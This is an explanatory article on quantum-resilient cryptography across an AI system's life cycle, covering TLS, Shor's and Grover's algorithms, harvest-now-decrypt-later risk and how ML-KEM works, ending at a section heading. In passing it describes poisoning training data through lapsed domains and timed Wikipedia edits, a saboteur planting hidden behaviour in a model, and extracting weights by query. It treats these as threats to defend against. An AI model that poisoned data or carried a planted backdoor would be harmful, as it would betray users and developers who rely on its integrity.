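# Quantum-Resilient Cryptography for AI Systems: Crypto-Agility, Hardware Enclaves and Chains of Trust

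## What cryptography does in an AI system

Quantum-resilient cryptography runs on ordinary computers but should withstand an attacker with a large quantum computer. It matters to AI developers because they rely on older cryptography at nearly every step, from gathering training data to answering a user's question. Which of the older methods need replacing depends on where developers use them and for what purpose.

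Cryptography does three jobs in an AI system. Secrecy stops outsiders from reading data such as users' prompts or the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that let anyone who has them run the model. Integrity makes any change to a file or message detectable. Proof of identity ties a file or message to whoever made or sent it. Secrecy is of little use without proof of identity, because an impostor at the other end of an encrypted connection can read the prompt.

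### The basic tools

Symmetric encryption uses the same key, a secret string of bits, to encrypt and decrypt data. It is fast enough to encrypt terabytes of data. The usual choice is AES with a 256-bit key. *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five partner agencies, calls it the de facto industry standard. Modern versions add a short tag, computed from the key and the data, that reveals any tampering. The sender and receiver must both hold the key before they can use it, and getting it to both of them is difficult.

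A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, typically 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build two files with the same hash. Hashing needs no key, so an attacker who can replace both the file and its hash will go undetected. A hash therefore shows that a file has not changed only if the person checking has a trustworthy copy of the original hash.

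In public-key cryptography, the owner of a pair of keys publishes one and keeps the other private. One use is key exchange, which gives two parties the shared secret key that symmetric encryption requires. In the classic version, Diffie–Hellman, both sides agree openly on a prime number *p* and a base *g*. One side picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder of *g*^*a* after division by *p*, while the other picks *b* and sends the remainder of *g*^*b*. Each then raises what it received to its own secret power and takes the remainder again, so both arrive at the remainder of *g*^(*ab*). With *p* = 23 and *g* = 5, the secrets 7 and 3 give public values of 17 and 10, and both sides end up with 14.

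An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 17 and 10 and has to recover the secret 7 from 17. This takes a few minutes by hand with numbers this small, but no known method lets an ordinary computer do it in any useful time when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. Most current systems use points on an elliptic curve instead of powers, which allows much shorter keys. P-256, a 256-bit curve, is among the most common. In key encapsulation, which is closely related to key exchange, one party uses the other's public key to send it a fresh shared secret.

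Digital signatures are the other main use of key pairs. The owner computes a signature from the private key and the hash of a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but producing a valid one requires the private key. A valid signature shows who signed the message and that it has not changed since, but does not keep the message secret.

A public key is a number that doesn't identify its owner, so it is usually accompanied by a certificate. This is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that the key belongs to a given website or company. The authority's own key must be vouched for too, usually by a further certificate, and the series must end at a root of trust, a key that people accept without further proof. Makers of browsers and operating systems ship their products with a list of these root keys. The whole series, in which each key is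 used to vouch for the next, is called a chain of trust.

### A prompt on its way to a model server

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, imagine a user who asks a chatbot which medical condition has turned their shadow the wrong colour. The question is silly, but a real one of its kind would be private. It travels over TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind HTTPS. Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, sets out the current standard, and a first connection goes roughly like this:

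1. The user's browser sends a random number, a list of the algorithms it supports and its half of a key exchange.
2. The server picks from the list and returns its own half. Both sides now compute the same secret, and they encrypt everything from here on.
3. The server sends its certificate, followed by a signature over the entire conversation so far.
4. The server sends a check value computed from the shared secret and the conversation. The browser verifies all this and replies with a check value of its own.
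5. Both sides derive symmetric keys, and the prompt goes out under those.

Much of the connection's security depends on the signature in step 3. A certificate is public, so an impostor can copy one, but only the holder of the matching private key can sign. The signature also covers the whole conversation, so if an attacker swapped one of the key-exchange halves or removed the stronger algorithms from the browser's list, the two sides would have different records and the check would fail. The connection uses public-key methods for these few opening messages, then symmetric encryption for the prompt and the answer.

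TLS 1.3 also stopped using the server's long-term key to protect the session secret directly. The client and server now each use a temporary key for the exchange, and the 2026 text forbids reusing these keys between connections, so someone who records the traffic and later steals the server's private key still cannot read it. TLS leaves message lengths visible unless the endpoints pad the messages. It always identifies the server, but identifying the user is optional, and users normally log in with a password or an access key inside the encrypted channel.

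The CA/Browser Forum (2025), where certificate authorities and browser makers set the rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of public TLS certificates in steps from 398 days to 47. The limit has been 200 days since 15 March 2026 (Stanford University IT, *Certificates limited to 199-day expirations*). Few operators will want to renew by hand every six weeks, so the change pushes them towards automatic replacement. Root certificates, by contrast, often stay in use for ten years or more.

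All this proves that the browser has reached the provider's server, but not which model answers. A sound TLS connection would deliver the reply in Allen and colleagues' example intact, even though it diagnoses a fatal shadow disease and demands a payment in cryptocurrency.

### Storage, transit and use

The server decrypts the prompt because the model needs readable input. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2023), an industry group, distinguishes three states of data: at rest (in storage), in transit across a network, and in use while a processor works on it. Disk encryption protects data at rest and TLS protects data in transit, but ordinary encryption does not protect data in use. According to *confidential computing*, by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), a cloud service processes data in clear text, and unauthorised people may read or change it during processing.

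Weights have the same problem as prompts. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Security Priorities* that an operator has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so they can be stolen at that point no matter how well the disks and cables are protected. An administrator with full control of the machine, or an intruder who gains the same control, can read them from memory.

Protection for data in use has so far come mostly from hardware. The processor protects an area called an enclave, which the machine's owner and operating system are not meant to be able to read or alter. It is also mathematically possible to compute on data while it stays encrypted, but Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judged such methods still inefficient at the scale of large language models.

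### One model from training data to tool calls

A model's life cycle starts with data collection. Much training data comes from the public web, so the main risk is usually that an attacker will change it, not read it. Some curated datasets are lists of links to material on other people's websites, and some of those sites are on domains whose owners have let them lapse. Anyone who buys such a domain can control what the next downloader receives. The NSA guide estimates that effective poisoning by this route costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 for one dataset, COYO-700M. The defense is also cheap. The curator publishes a hash of every item, and the downloader discards any item that doesn't match its hash.

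A hash can show whether a file has changed since it was hashed, but not whether its contents were good to begin with. For example, Wikipedia takes snapshots at known times, so an attacker can make malicious edits just before one, and the curator will then hash the poisoned page. The guide cites an analysis in which attackers could have poisoned as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. Signatures have the same limit, but they do show who is answerable for the data. The guide advises signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign the revision. Licensed data and private records, such as hospital files, must also be kept secret.

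Allen and colleagues divide the next stage, training, into pretraining from random weights, post-training to add or adjust abilities, and fine-tuning for a particular task. A large run can use tens of thousands of processors that constantly exchange partial results. The assets now include the training code and the checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained weights and can represent months of computing. A rival company or a foreign intelligence service would want to copy these assets, while a saboteur, possibly an employee, might try to plant a hidden behaviour in the model. *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with this kind of sabotage, describes a log that could record the weights before and after every training step, along with the random seeds and the batch of data. Keeping all of this for a large model would take enormous storage, so developers would presumably keep only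 hashes of much of it. The log can be used to build a provenance record, which is a signed account of the data, code and steps used to make a model.

Once training ends, the asset to protect shrinks to a set of files containing the model's weights, which makes it easier both to guard and to steal. Gekker and colleagues put the investment behind such weights in the billions of dollars. The owner can encrypt the files with a symmetric key but must then protect the key, which operators commonly keep in a separate service that releases it only to machines with the right credentials. An attacker might also replace the weights with a doctored version, and *AI Integrity* recommends regularly checking the model in service against a reference hash. This matters even for weights that anyone may download. *AgenTEE* (2026), a paper on running AI agents securely on small devices, cites research in which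 removing a single critical parameter ruined a model's output.

Evaluation raises the question of whether the model under test is the one customers will get. Testers can sign a hash of the weight files together with their results. This ties the results to those files, but it does not force the developer to serve them afterwards. Allen and colleagues remark that it is not uncommon for organisations to be suspected of running a different program from the one they claim to run. The test questions must also be kept secret, since a developer who obtains them can train on them.

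The developer then delivers the weights, often to a cloud company's data centres. Gekker and colleagues point out that partnerships with cloud companies also move customer data and hard-won knowledge about running large models between companies. Open weights don't need to be kept secret, so cryptography only has to protect their integrity and verify their origin. Downloading a model over HTTPS proves which website supplied the file, but proving who made the model requires the developer's signature on the model itself.

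Inference, or running the trained model, involves the user's prompt, the answer, the model's weights and the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results to speed up each reply. Eavesdroppers on the network may want the prompts, and so may someone inside the provider. Allen and colleagues note that an operator could secretly sell names and medical conditions to advertisers or insurers. They also describe a theft that encryption cannot prevent, in which an ordinary customer sends carefully chosen queries and reconstructs parts of the model from the answers. Researchers estimated that extracting the weights of one layer of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo this way would cost about $8,000.

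Finally, a model working as an agent calls outside tools, for example to search a company's files. Many agents do this through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard whose software kits had passed 400 million downloads a month by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The asset here is an access token, a string that the agent's software sends to the tool's server with every request. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how the software gets one. The software first contacts the tool's server, which rejects the request and directs the software to an authorization server. The user approves access there in a browser, and the software receives a short code that it exchanges for a token.

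A hash protects the exchange of an authorization code for an access token. The client software generates a secret at the start, sends only its hash, and must later present the secret with the code, so a thief who intercepts only the code cannot get a token. The token has no such protection, and anyone who holds it can use it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires authorization servers to use HTTPS and tool servers to reject tokens issued for other servers, and it recommends short-lived tokens. Authorization is optional, however, so a tool server may accept requests without a token.

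The table below lists the public-key operations at each stage, since post-quantum algorithms replace these. Symmetric encryption and hashes also appear throughout the life cycle, but their keys and reference values usually arrive through one of these public-key operations.

| Stage | Main assets | Key exchange | Signatures and certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Datasets, lists of hashes | HTTPS downloads; transfers of private data | Certificates of source websites; signatures on datasets and revisions |
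| Training | Data, code, checkpoints | Encrypted links between machines and sites | Credentials of machines and staff; signed code and logs |
| Storage of weights | Weight files and the keys to them | Connections to the key-management service | Certificates of machines that request a key; signed reference hashes |
| Evaluation | Unreleased model, test questions, results | Remote access for outside testers | Signed results tied to a hash of the weights |
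| Delivery | Weights, serving software | Transfers to data centres; public downloads | Developer's signature on the model; certificate of the download site |
| Inference | Prompts, answers, weights, key-value cache | TLS handshake between user and provider | Server's certificate and its signature on the handshake; signed hardware statements where enclaves are in use |
| Tool calls | Access tokens, data behind the tools | TLS to the authorization server and to remote tool servers | Certificates of those servers; signatures on tokens, where the issuer uses them |

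## 1994 to 2015: how quantum computers threaten encryption and signatures

In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at AT&T, showed that a quantum computer could quickly solve the two problems that most public-key cryptography relied on. One is factoring, or finding the primes that multiply to give a large number. The other is the discrete logarithm, which means recovering the secret exponent in a Diffie–Hellman exchange. Nobody knew how to build such a computer. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* acknowledged that small ones might be possible while large ones could run into fundamental difficulties.

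### Factoring by finding a period

Factoring matters because of RSA, a public-key method from the 1970s that is still common in signatures. An RSA public key contains a large number *n*, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key.

Shor's algorithm finds the factors of *n* indirectly. If a number *x* shares no factor with *n*, the remainders of *x*, *x*², *x*³ and so on after division by *n* eventually reach 1 and then repeat. The number of steps it takes to reach 1 is the period. For *n* = 15 and *x* = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then 7 again, so the period is 4 and 7⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15. It also equals (7² − 1) × (7² + 1), or 48 × 50. Neither 48 nor 50 is a multiple of 15, so each must share a factor with 15. The greatest common divisor of 48 and 15 is 3, and that of 50 and 15 is 5.

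Some choices of *x* fail. With *x* = 14, the period is 2 and 14 + 1 is 15, so the method returns the number it started from. The method also fails when the period is odd. Shor proved that a random *x* works at least half the time when *n* is the product of two different odd primes, so a few attempts are enough.

Finding the period is the hard part. The *n* in a typical 2,048-bit RSA key has 617 digits, and its period can have hundreds of digits too, far too many remainders for an ordinary computer to list. A quantum computer can hold a combination of many values at once, known as a superposition. Each value has an amplitude, a number whose squared size gives the probability of seeing that value when someone reads the memory. Reading yields one value and destroys the rest, so it is not enough to compute every answer at once and look. The algorithm must first make the amplitudes of the useless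 values cancel, which is possible because amplitudes can be negative or complex. For 15 it runs like this:

1. Put a first register into an equal superposition of the numbers 0 to 255. (Shor's rule calls for a power of two that is at least *n*², here 225.)
2. For each number *a* in the first register, compute the remainder of 7^*a* in a second register. These remainders repeat every four places.
3. Apply a Fourier transform to the first register, which turns a repeating pattern into its frequencies. All amplitudes cancel except those at multiples of 256/4, or 64.
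4. Read the first register. The result is 0, 64, 128 or 192, with equal probability.
5. Divide by 256. A reading of 64 or 192 gives 1/4 or 3/4, and the denominator is the period. A reading of 128 gives 1/2, but 7² leaves 4 and not 1, so the next thing to try is twice 2. A reading of 0 is worthless and means another run.

With larger numbers, the period seldom divides the register size evenly, so the likely readings are only close to the right multiples. An ordinary computer then recovers the period by finding the nearest fraction with a small enough denominator.

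Shor calculated that the number of quantum steps needed to break a key grows only slightly faster than the square of the key's length, so doubling the length means the attacker needs a little over four times as many steps. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in the Quantum World*, therefore ruled out longer RSA or elliptic-curve keys as a remedy.

### Why elliptic curves fall to the same idea

In the toy Diffie–Hellman exchange of the previous section, the prime was 23, the base was 5, and one side published 17, the remainder of 5^7, while keeping the power 7 secret. An eavesdropper with a quantum computer would compute 5^*a* × 17^(−*b*), again keeping only remainders, for a superposition of all pairs *a* and *b*. The result equals 5^(*a* − 7*b*), so it stays the same whenever *a* goes up by 7 and *b* goes up by 1. Fourier transforms on the two registers holding *a* and *b* would reveal this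 repeating pattern, from which the eavesdropper could work out the secret 7.

Elliptic-curve cryptography replaces multiplication with a rule for adding two points on a curve to get a third. The private key is a number *k*, and the public key is the point *Q*, the sum of *k* copies of a standard point *P*. The attacker computes *aP* − *bQ*, which equals (*a* − *kb*)*P* and so repeats when *a* increases by *k* and *b* by 1. The same argument works for any kind of point that a quantum computer can add quickly.

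The short keys that made elliptic curves attractive don't protect them from quantum computers. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) rates a 256-bit curve such as P-256 as equal in strength to 3,072-bit RSA against ordinary computers, but rates both at zero against Shor's algorithm. A quantum computer also handles much smaller numbers when attacking the curve than when attacking RSA.

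### Grover's algorithm, AES and hashes

Nobody has found a comparable hidden period in AES or in a good hash function, so an attacker has to search. *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search* (Grover, 1996) showed how a quantum computer can find one marked item among *N* in about √*N* steps, while an ordinary computer needs *N*/2 on average.

The algorithm starts with equal amplitudes on all the items and repeats two operations. It flips the sign of the marked item's amplitude, then reflects every amplitude about their average. With four items, each amplitude starts at 1/2. Flipping the marked one to −1/2 lowers the average to 1/4. Reflection then takes the marked amplitude to 1 and the other three to 0, so a reading is certain to find the marked item. With more items, each round adds only about 2/√*N* to the marked amplitude, so it takes on the order of √*N* rounds to make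 a reading likely to succeed.

For AES with a 256-bit key, √*N* is 2^128. At a billion rounds per second, which is very generous to the attacker, the search would take about 10^22 years. Splitting the keys among a million machines makes it only a thousand times faster. AES-128 needs 2^64 rounds, which would take one machine nearly 600 years at the same speed. Because the number of rounds grows with the square root of the number of keys, Grover's algorithm is said to halve the effective key length. Mosca advised doubling the key length for symmetric encryption.

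Grover also cites a proof that any quantum search needs at least order √*N* steps if it uses no information about the problem's structure. The proof does not rule out an attack that exploits undiscovered structure in AES.

Hashes remain secure for the same reason. To swap a model's weights without changing their 256-bit hash, an attacker must find a second file with the same hash, which again takes about 2^128 quantum steps. Finding two files with the same hash is easier when the attacker can choose both, but that still takes around 2^128 attempts on an ordinary computer, and the known quantum algorithms save little once their memory use is counted.

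### Reading later and forging later

The quantum threat to AI systems therefore lies in two public-key operations, key exchange and signatures, which fail in different ways and at different times. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) calls the threat to key exchange "Harvest Now, Decrypt Later" and the threat to signatures "Trust Now, Forge Later".

Harvesting means recording encrypted traffic today to decrypt once a capable quantum computer exists. A recorded TLS connection includes both public keys from the key exchange. Shor's algorithm can recover a temporary private key from either one, and the attacker can then compute the AES key on an ordinary computer, without having to break AES. The temporary keys in TLS 1.3 do not prevent this.

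Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues (2026), in *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks*, simulated the whole attack without a quantum computer. They altered standard encryption software so that it wrote out the temporary private keys that Shor's algorithm would find. Using only those keys and the recorded traffic, a separate program decrypted the traffic for every protocol they tried, including TLS 1.3. TLS 1.3 can update its keys during a long connection, but this did not prevent decryption because it derives each new key from the last without adding fresh randomness.

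Temporary keys do slow the attack. In older connections that used RSA to send the secret, breaking one server key opens every session recorded under it, while TLS 1.3 normally requires a separate quantum computation for each session. If one computation took an hour, a thousand recorded chats would occupy the machine for about six weeks. A collector would have to choose which sessions to break, and could use metadata to do so, since the server's name and the chosen key exchange usually travel unencrypted. Blanco-Romero and colleagues point out that a collector can discard the sessions with post-quantum protection and concentrate on the rest.

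An attacker who derives a private signing key from its public key can sign anything the real owner could, including a website's certificate, an update for a chip or a doctored set of weights. This cannot undo a check that someone made years earlier. A browser that verified a server in 2026 was talking to the right server, even if an attacker derives the server's key in 2036. But anything that still accepts the old key once the attack exists is at risk, including archives. A forger could sign a false provenance record and date it 2026, and no one could tell it from a real one by the signature alone.

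The owner of a signing key can prevent forged signatures by revoking the old key at any time before the attack becomes possible, provided every device that relies on it can learn of the change. However, a sender cannot retroactively protect encrypted traffic that someone has already recorded.

### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Waterloo, proposed a simple test of how urgent this is. He presented it at a workshop in 2013 and set it out in print two years later. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years it will take to move to new algorithms, and *z* the years until someone can break the old ones. There is a problem if

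*x* + *y* > *z*.

The last message sent under the old algorithm goes out *y* years from now and must stay secret for *x* years after that, so it is at risk if the attack arrives in year *z*, before year *x* + *y*. In Mosca's example, data must stay secret for five years and the attack is 15 years away, which leaves less than ten years to migrate. If *y* alone is greater than *z*, the organisation will still be using broken cryptography when the attack comes.

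The messages at risk are those sent between year *z* − *x* and year *y*. When *x* is larger than *z*, this window opens in the past, so some messages already sent are at risk even if migration finishes tomorrow.

The weak point is that nobody knows *z*. In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, Mosca (2015) called a large-scale machine a medium-term threat. That August, the NSA announced its plan to move to quantum-resistant algorithms. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier had expected practical quantum computers to take 30 to 40 years, but in *NSA Plans for a Post-Quantum World* (Schneier, 2015) he dropped that estimate and deferred to the agency, which was acting as though they would come much sooner. Estimates of how large a machine is required have since fallen a long way.

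Using the most likely date for *z* is a mistake, because a loss of secrecy is permanent and a planner should want better than even odds. The examples below set *z* at eight years from December 2026. Experts surveyed by the Global Risk Institute in 2024, in a survey cited by Mothukuri and Parizi, put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer by 2034 at 34%. *z* also need not depend on a quantum computer. Cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), infers from the agency's December warning that ordinary computers may be able to break 256-bit elliptic curves.

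### Four cases from an AI system

A US executive order of June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, provides a reference point for *y*. It gives the government's most important systems until the end of 2030 to migrate key exchange and the end of 2031 to migrate signatures, about four and five years away. The lifetimes for prompts, weights and chips are assumptions.

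| Asset | *x* | *y* | *x* + *y* | If the attack comes in 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records sent to a developer for training | 25–50 | 4 | 29–54 | Exposed |
| A user's private prompts | 10 | 1 | 11 | Exposed |
| Weights of a commercial model | 2 | 4 | 6 | Safe, with two years to spare |
| Signing key fixed in an AI chip | 6 | 5 | 11 | Forgeable for the last three years |

Readers who assume a different date can compare it with the fourth column. An attack 15 years away would affect only the patient records, while one four years away would affect all four entries.

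**Patient records.** The figure of 25 to 50 years comes from Blanco-Romero and colleagues. Even an instant migration would not satisfy the inequality, since *x* alone is more than three times *z*. If a hospital sent records over a conventional connection this year and someone recorded the traffic, the hospital can no longer protect those records. It can protect future transfers before its whole network migrates by encrypting the files with AES-256 and delivering the key by hand.

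The risk from biological data may also grow with time. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), on the security of devices that read the brain, describes collectors who keep neural recordings because later AI models will infer more from them. Decryption is only part of the problem, so *x* should reflect what future models could learn from the data.

**Prompts.** Ten years is a compromise, because prompts range from recipe requests to questions about a diagnosis, for which the patient-record figure would be fairer. Migration is quick because much of the web has already moved to post-quantum protection. Blanco-Romero and colleagues cite a figure of over half of human-initiated traffic on Cloudflare's network in late 2025. The exposed prompts are those from the past two years and the next one, if they travelled without that protection. Deleting the provider's logs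 after 30 days does not help, because whoever recorded the traffic keeps their own copy. AES-256 protects prompts in the provider's storage against a quantum computer, unless the AES key itself crossed the network under an older key exchange.

NCC Group's *Post-quantum cryptography overview* (2016) defines *x* for signatures as how long they must remain trustworthy. Suppose a manufacturer needs five years to stop shipping chips that accept only firmware signed with the old key, and the last of those chips run for six years. If a quantum computer that can forge these signatures arrives in year 8, an attacker could sign malicious firmware for the chips until year 11. Recording data today doesn't help the attacker, and the owner can still avoid the attack by scrapping the chips early. That means buying new hardware, and a small model built into a car or a medical device might have to last 15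 years instead of six.

### Are model weights the main target?

The value of harvested weights to a thief depends on what they are worth when decrypted, although their high production cost makes them a natural target. If a commercial model keeps its edge for two years, a thief who records the encrypted weights in 2026 and decrypts them in 2034 gets a model that was overtaken six years earlier. Blanco-Romero and colleagues list healthcare, government and finance as the sectors whose data stays valuable for decades, and they think data that loses its sensitivity quickly can wait longer for protection.

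However, weights are cheap to store. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills a terabyte, and tape for that costs about $5. Weights may also take little computation to decrypt, since one quantum computation could open a connection that carried all or much of a model. Opening a chat session takes just as much computation, and the session may contain nothing of interest. A spy agency that happened to record weights from a cable would have little reason to delete them.

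An eavesdropper's main difficulty is tapping the right cable. Developers move model weights between data centres relatively seldom, and often over private links, while prompts cross the public internet all day. A spy who wants a current model would do better to steal it from a server's memory.

Two years is also too short for some models. Weights can memorise parts of their training data, so a model trained on patient records or classified material may need to stay secret as long as that data does. A model that can help with weapons design remains dangerous even after better ones exist. But private prompts and sensitive training data seem more likely to be the main harvesting targets than ordinary commercial weights.

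### Evidence that anyone is collecting

The bluntest public statement came from the NSA, which declared on 2 December 2026 that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information" to decrypt later. It named no country and gave no evidence. The executive order, issued less than six months earlier, refers only to a risk. In earlier joint guidance, the NSA and two other US agencies wrote that adversaries may be doing this. Mothukuri and Parizi attribute that caution to the sensitivity of intelligence. They may be right, but the agencies would presumably have used the same words if they did not know.

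Assertions from outside government are no better supported. One expert told Tech Monitor that collection was a "sensible working assumption". Andersen Cheng, who founded a company that sells quantum-safe encryption and says he coined "harvest now, decrypt later" in 2015, told the same outlet that heads of several Western intelligence agencies had warned that collection was happening.

Mothukuri and Parizi also point to two incidents of misrouted internet traffic. In June 2019 a faulty announcement by a Swiss data centre company sent traffic for large European mobile networks through China Telecom for more than two hours. In April 2020 Russia's Rostelecom wrongly announced routes for over 8,000 blocks of addresses, many belonging to companies such as Google and Amazon, and drew in their traffic for about an hour. The two researchers acknowledge that both could have been configuration errors.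 Both would also have been poor ways to harvest encrypted traffic, because a recording is useless without the connection's opening messages, and a brief diversion misses those messages for every session already under way.

The case that states could do this is much stronger. Blanco-Romero and colleagues cite official US reviews and the Snowden disclosures as documentation of very large-scale interception. They estimate that, at commercial cloud prices, storing 1% of a year's global internet traffic would cost about $1.1 billion a year, and storing all of it would cost $107 billion. Tape would be cheaper. These figures exclude the cost of tapping the cables, which they describe as substantial.

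So states intercept traffic in bulk, and a rich state could afford to store much of it. None of these sources identifies an archive being kept for later decryption by a quantum computer. The lack of a known archive is only weak evidence against harvesting, because a passive tap on a cable leaves no trace for the victim to find.

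## 2016 to 2025: the replacement algorithms and how they work

Organisations could not start replacing their key exchange and signatures until they had algorithms that experts had tried and failed to break. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a public competition to find some. Federal agencies must follow NIST's cryptographic standards, and many companies adopt them. NIST received 82 candidates, according to its *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024).

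Anyone could try to break a candidate and publish the result. NIST cut the field in 2019 and again in 2020, and NIST's news log dates its choice of four winners to 5 July 2022. Kyber was for key encapsulation, while Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+ were for signatures. On 13 August 2024 three of the four became Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) under new names:

- ML-KEM (FIPS 203), from Kyber, for key encapsulation
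- ML-DSA (FIPS 204), from Dilithium, for signatures
- SLH-DSA (FIPS 205), from SPHINCS+, also for signatures

NIST (2024) encouraged system administrators to begin switching as soon as possible. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on the difficulty of certain lattice problems, while SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. Falcon has not yet been standardized.

### Learning with errors

The computer scientist Oded Regev introduced the problem behind ML-KEM in 2005. The problem is to solve a set of linear equations whose right-hand sides are all slightly wrong.

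Suppose the private key is a pair of numbers, *x* = 3 and *y* = 7, and all arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by 97. The owner writes three equations that *x* and *y* satisfy, adds 1 to or subtracts 1 from each right-hand side, and publishes the altered equations as the public key.

| Published equation | True right-hand side (secret) |
|---|---|
| 14*x* + 62*y* ≈ 89 | 88 |
| 55*x* + 31*y* ≈ 90 | 91 |
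| 80*x* + 9*y* ≈ 13 | 12 |

Someone who wants to send the owner one bit adds up a random selection of these equations. For example, adding the top and bottom ones gives 94*x* + 71*y* ≈ 5, since 102 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 97. To send a 0, the sender transmits 94, 71 and 5. To send a 1, the sender adds 48, about half of 97, to the last number and transmits 94, 71 and 53.

The owner puts in the secret values and finds that 94 × 3 + 71 × 7 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 97. If the last number is 5, it differs from 3 by 2, so the bit is 0. If the last number is 53, the difference is 50, which is close to half of 97, so the bit is 1. The owner recovers the correct bit as long as the sum of the errors in the public key stays well below a quarter of 97.

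An eavesdropper has to find *x* and *y*. If the equations were exact, subtracting twice the middle equation from the top one would eliminate *y* and leave *x* by itself. With the published numbers, this gives *x* = 6 instead of the true value, 3, because the subtraction doubles one error and adds it to another. Each further elimination combines errors in the same way, and with hundreds of unknowns the answer is no better than a random guess.

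Anyone can break the toy version without algebra by trying all 9,409 possible pairs. ML-KEM-768, the version NIST recommends by default, has 768 unknowns. No one has proved that learning with errors is hard at that size. The evidence is that many people have looked for a fast method, on ordinary and quantum computers, without finding one.

### Module lattices

A lattice is an infinite, regular grid of points, usually in many dimensions. The exact right-hand sides that different secrets would produce form a lattice, and the published right-hand sides are a point slightly off it. Recovering the secret therefore means finding the nearest lattice point. This is easy by eye in two dimensions, but no known method is fast in hundreds of dimensions.

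In a generic lattice, the coefficients of the equations are independent of each other. A system of 768 equations in 768 unknowns has 589,824 coefficients, which take up about 885 kilobytes at 12 bits each. ML-KEM-768 builds a system of the same size from nine square blocks, arranged three by three, and only the first column of each block is random. Each later column is the previous one shifted down one place, with the bottom number moved to the top and its sign reversed. In a four-by-four block, for example, the column after 5, 1, 7, 2 would be −2, 5, 1, 7.

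The actual blocks have 256 columns, so 256 numbers determine each block and 2,304 numbers, or about 3.5 kilobytes, determine the whole system. Mathematicians treat each block as a polynomial, and a lattice built from such blocks is called a module lattice. A variant of the Fourier transform makes multiplying the blocks very fast.

The structure also shortens the messages. In the toy example, the sender transmitted three numbers to deliver one bit, and with 768 unknowns the sender would need 769. In a module lattice, the shifted columns turn one combination into 256 related equations, so the same 768 coefficients carry 256 bits. Schemes without this structure can shorten their messages in other ways, but FrodoKEM, the best known of these schemes, still has keys and ciphertexts more than ten times the size of ML-KEM's at equal strength.

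The drawback is that shifting the coordinates of a point in a module lattice in this way gives another point of the lattice. An attacker might be able to exploit this symmetry, which generic lattices lack, much as Shor's algorithm exploits a regularity in the older problems. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the most practical attacks essentially ignore the structure and treat the lattice as generic. The key sizes in the standards therefore rest on the assumption that nobody will find a way to use it. Quantum algorithms that Anthropic published in November 2026 do use it, but only for lattices far larger than the standard ones.

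### How ML-KEM delivers a shared secret

In a TLS connection, the browser can generate a fresh ML-KEM key pair and send the public key in its opening message. The server replies with a ciphertext, and the browser recovers the shared secret from it. The arithmetic resembles the toy example, but uses remainders after division by 3,329 instead of 97.

To generate the keys, the browser expands a random seed into the matrix **A**, which holds the nine blocks. It also picks a secret **s** and errors **e**, each made up of 768 numbers between −2 and 2, and computes

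**t** = **As** + **e**.

These are the noisy equations. The 1,184-byte public key consists of **t** and the 32-byte seed for **A**. The private key contains **s**, a copy of the public key, a hash of the public key, and a random value explained below.

Encapsulation begins with the server choosing 256 random bits, *m*. It hashes *m* together with the hash of the browser's public key, which produces the shared secret and a second string. From that string it derives small random numbers **y**, **e₁** and *e₂*, and computes

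**u** = **A**ᵀ**y** + **e₁** and *v* = **t**ᵀ**y** + *e₂* + 1665*m*.

The ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places. Here **y** determines which equations to add. The number 1,665 is half of 3,329, rounded up. The server rounds **u** and *v* to save space and sends them as a 1,088-byte ciphertext.

For decapsulation the browser computes *v* − **s**ᵀ**u**. Since **t** is **As** + **e**, the large terms cancel, leaving

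1665*m* + **e**ᵀ**y** + *e₂* − **s**ᵀ**e₁**.

Everything after 1665*m* is a sum of products of small numbers, so each of the 256 results lies near 0 or near 1,665, even after the server's rounding. The browser recovers *m* and hashes it as the server did to get the same shared secret. The chance that noise makes this fail is about 1 in 2^165.

If the browser stopped there, a dishonest sender could learn the private key. The sender could alter a ciphertext slightly and watch whether the connection still worked, which would reveal how close the noise was to the limit. Enough trials against the same key would reveal **s**. To prevent this, the browser encrypts *m* again and compares the result with the ciphertext it received. If they differ, it replaces the shared secret with a hash of the ciphertext and the random value from the private key. The sender sees only a failed connection, whatever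 the alteration was. NIST forbids software from revealing the outcome of the comparison in any form.

ML-KEM comes in three strengths, which NIST rates by comparison with searching for an AES key. Breaking ML-KEM-512 should take at least as much computing as finding a 128-bit AES key, ML-KEM-768 at least as much as a 192-bit key, and ML-KEM-1024 at least as much as a 256-bit key. These ratings are estimates based on the best attacks known today, and NIST plans to review the standard every five years.

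### How ML-DSA signs

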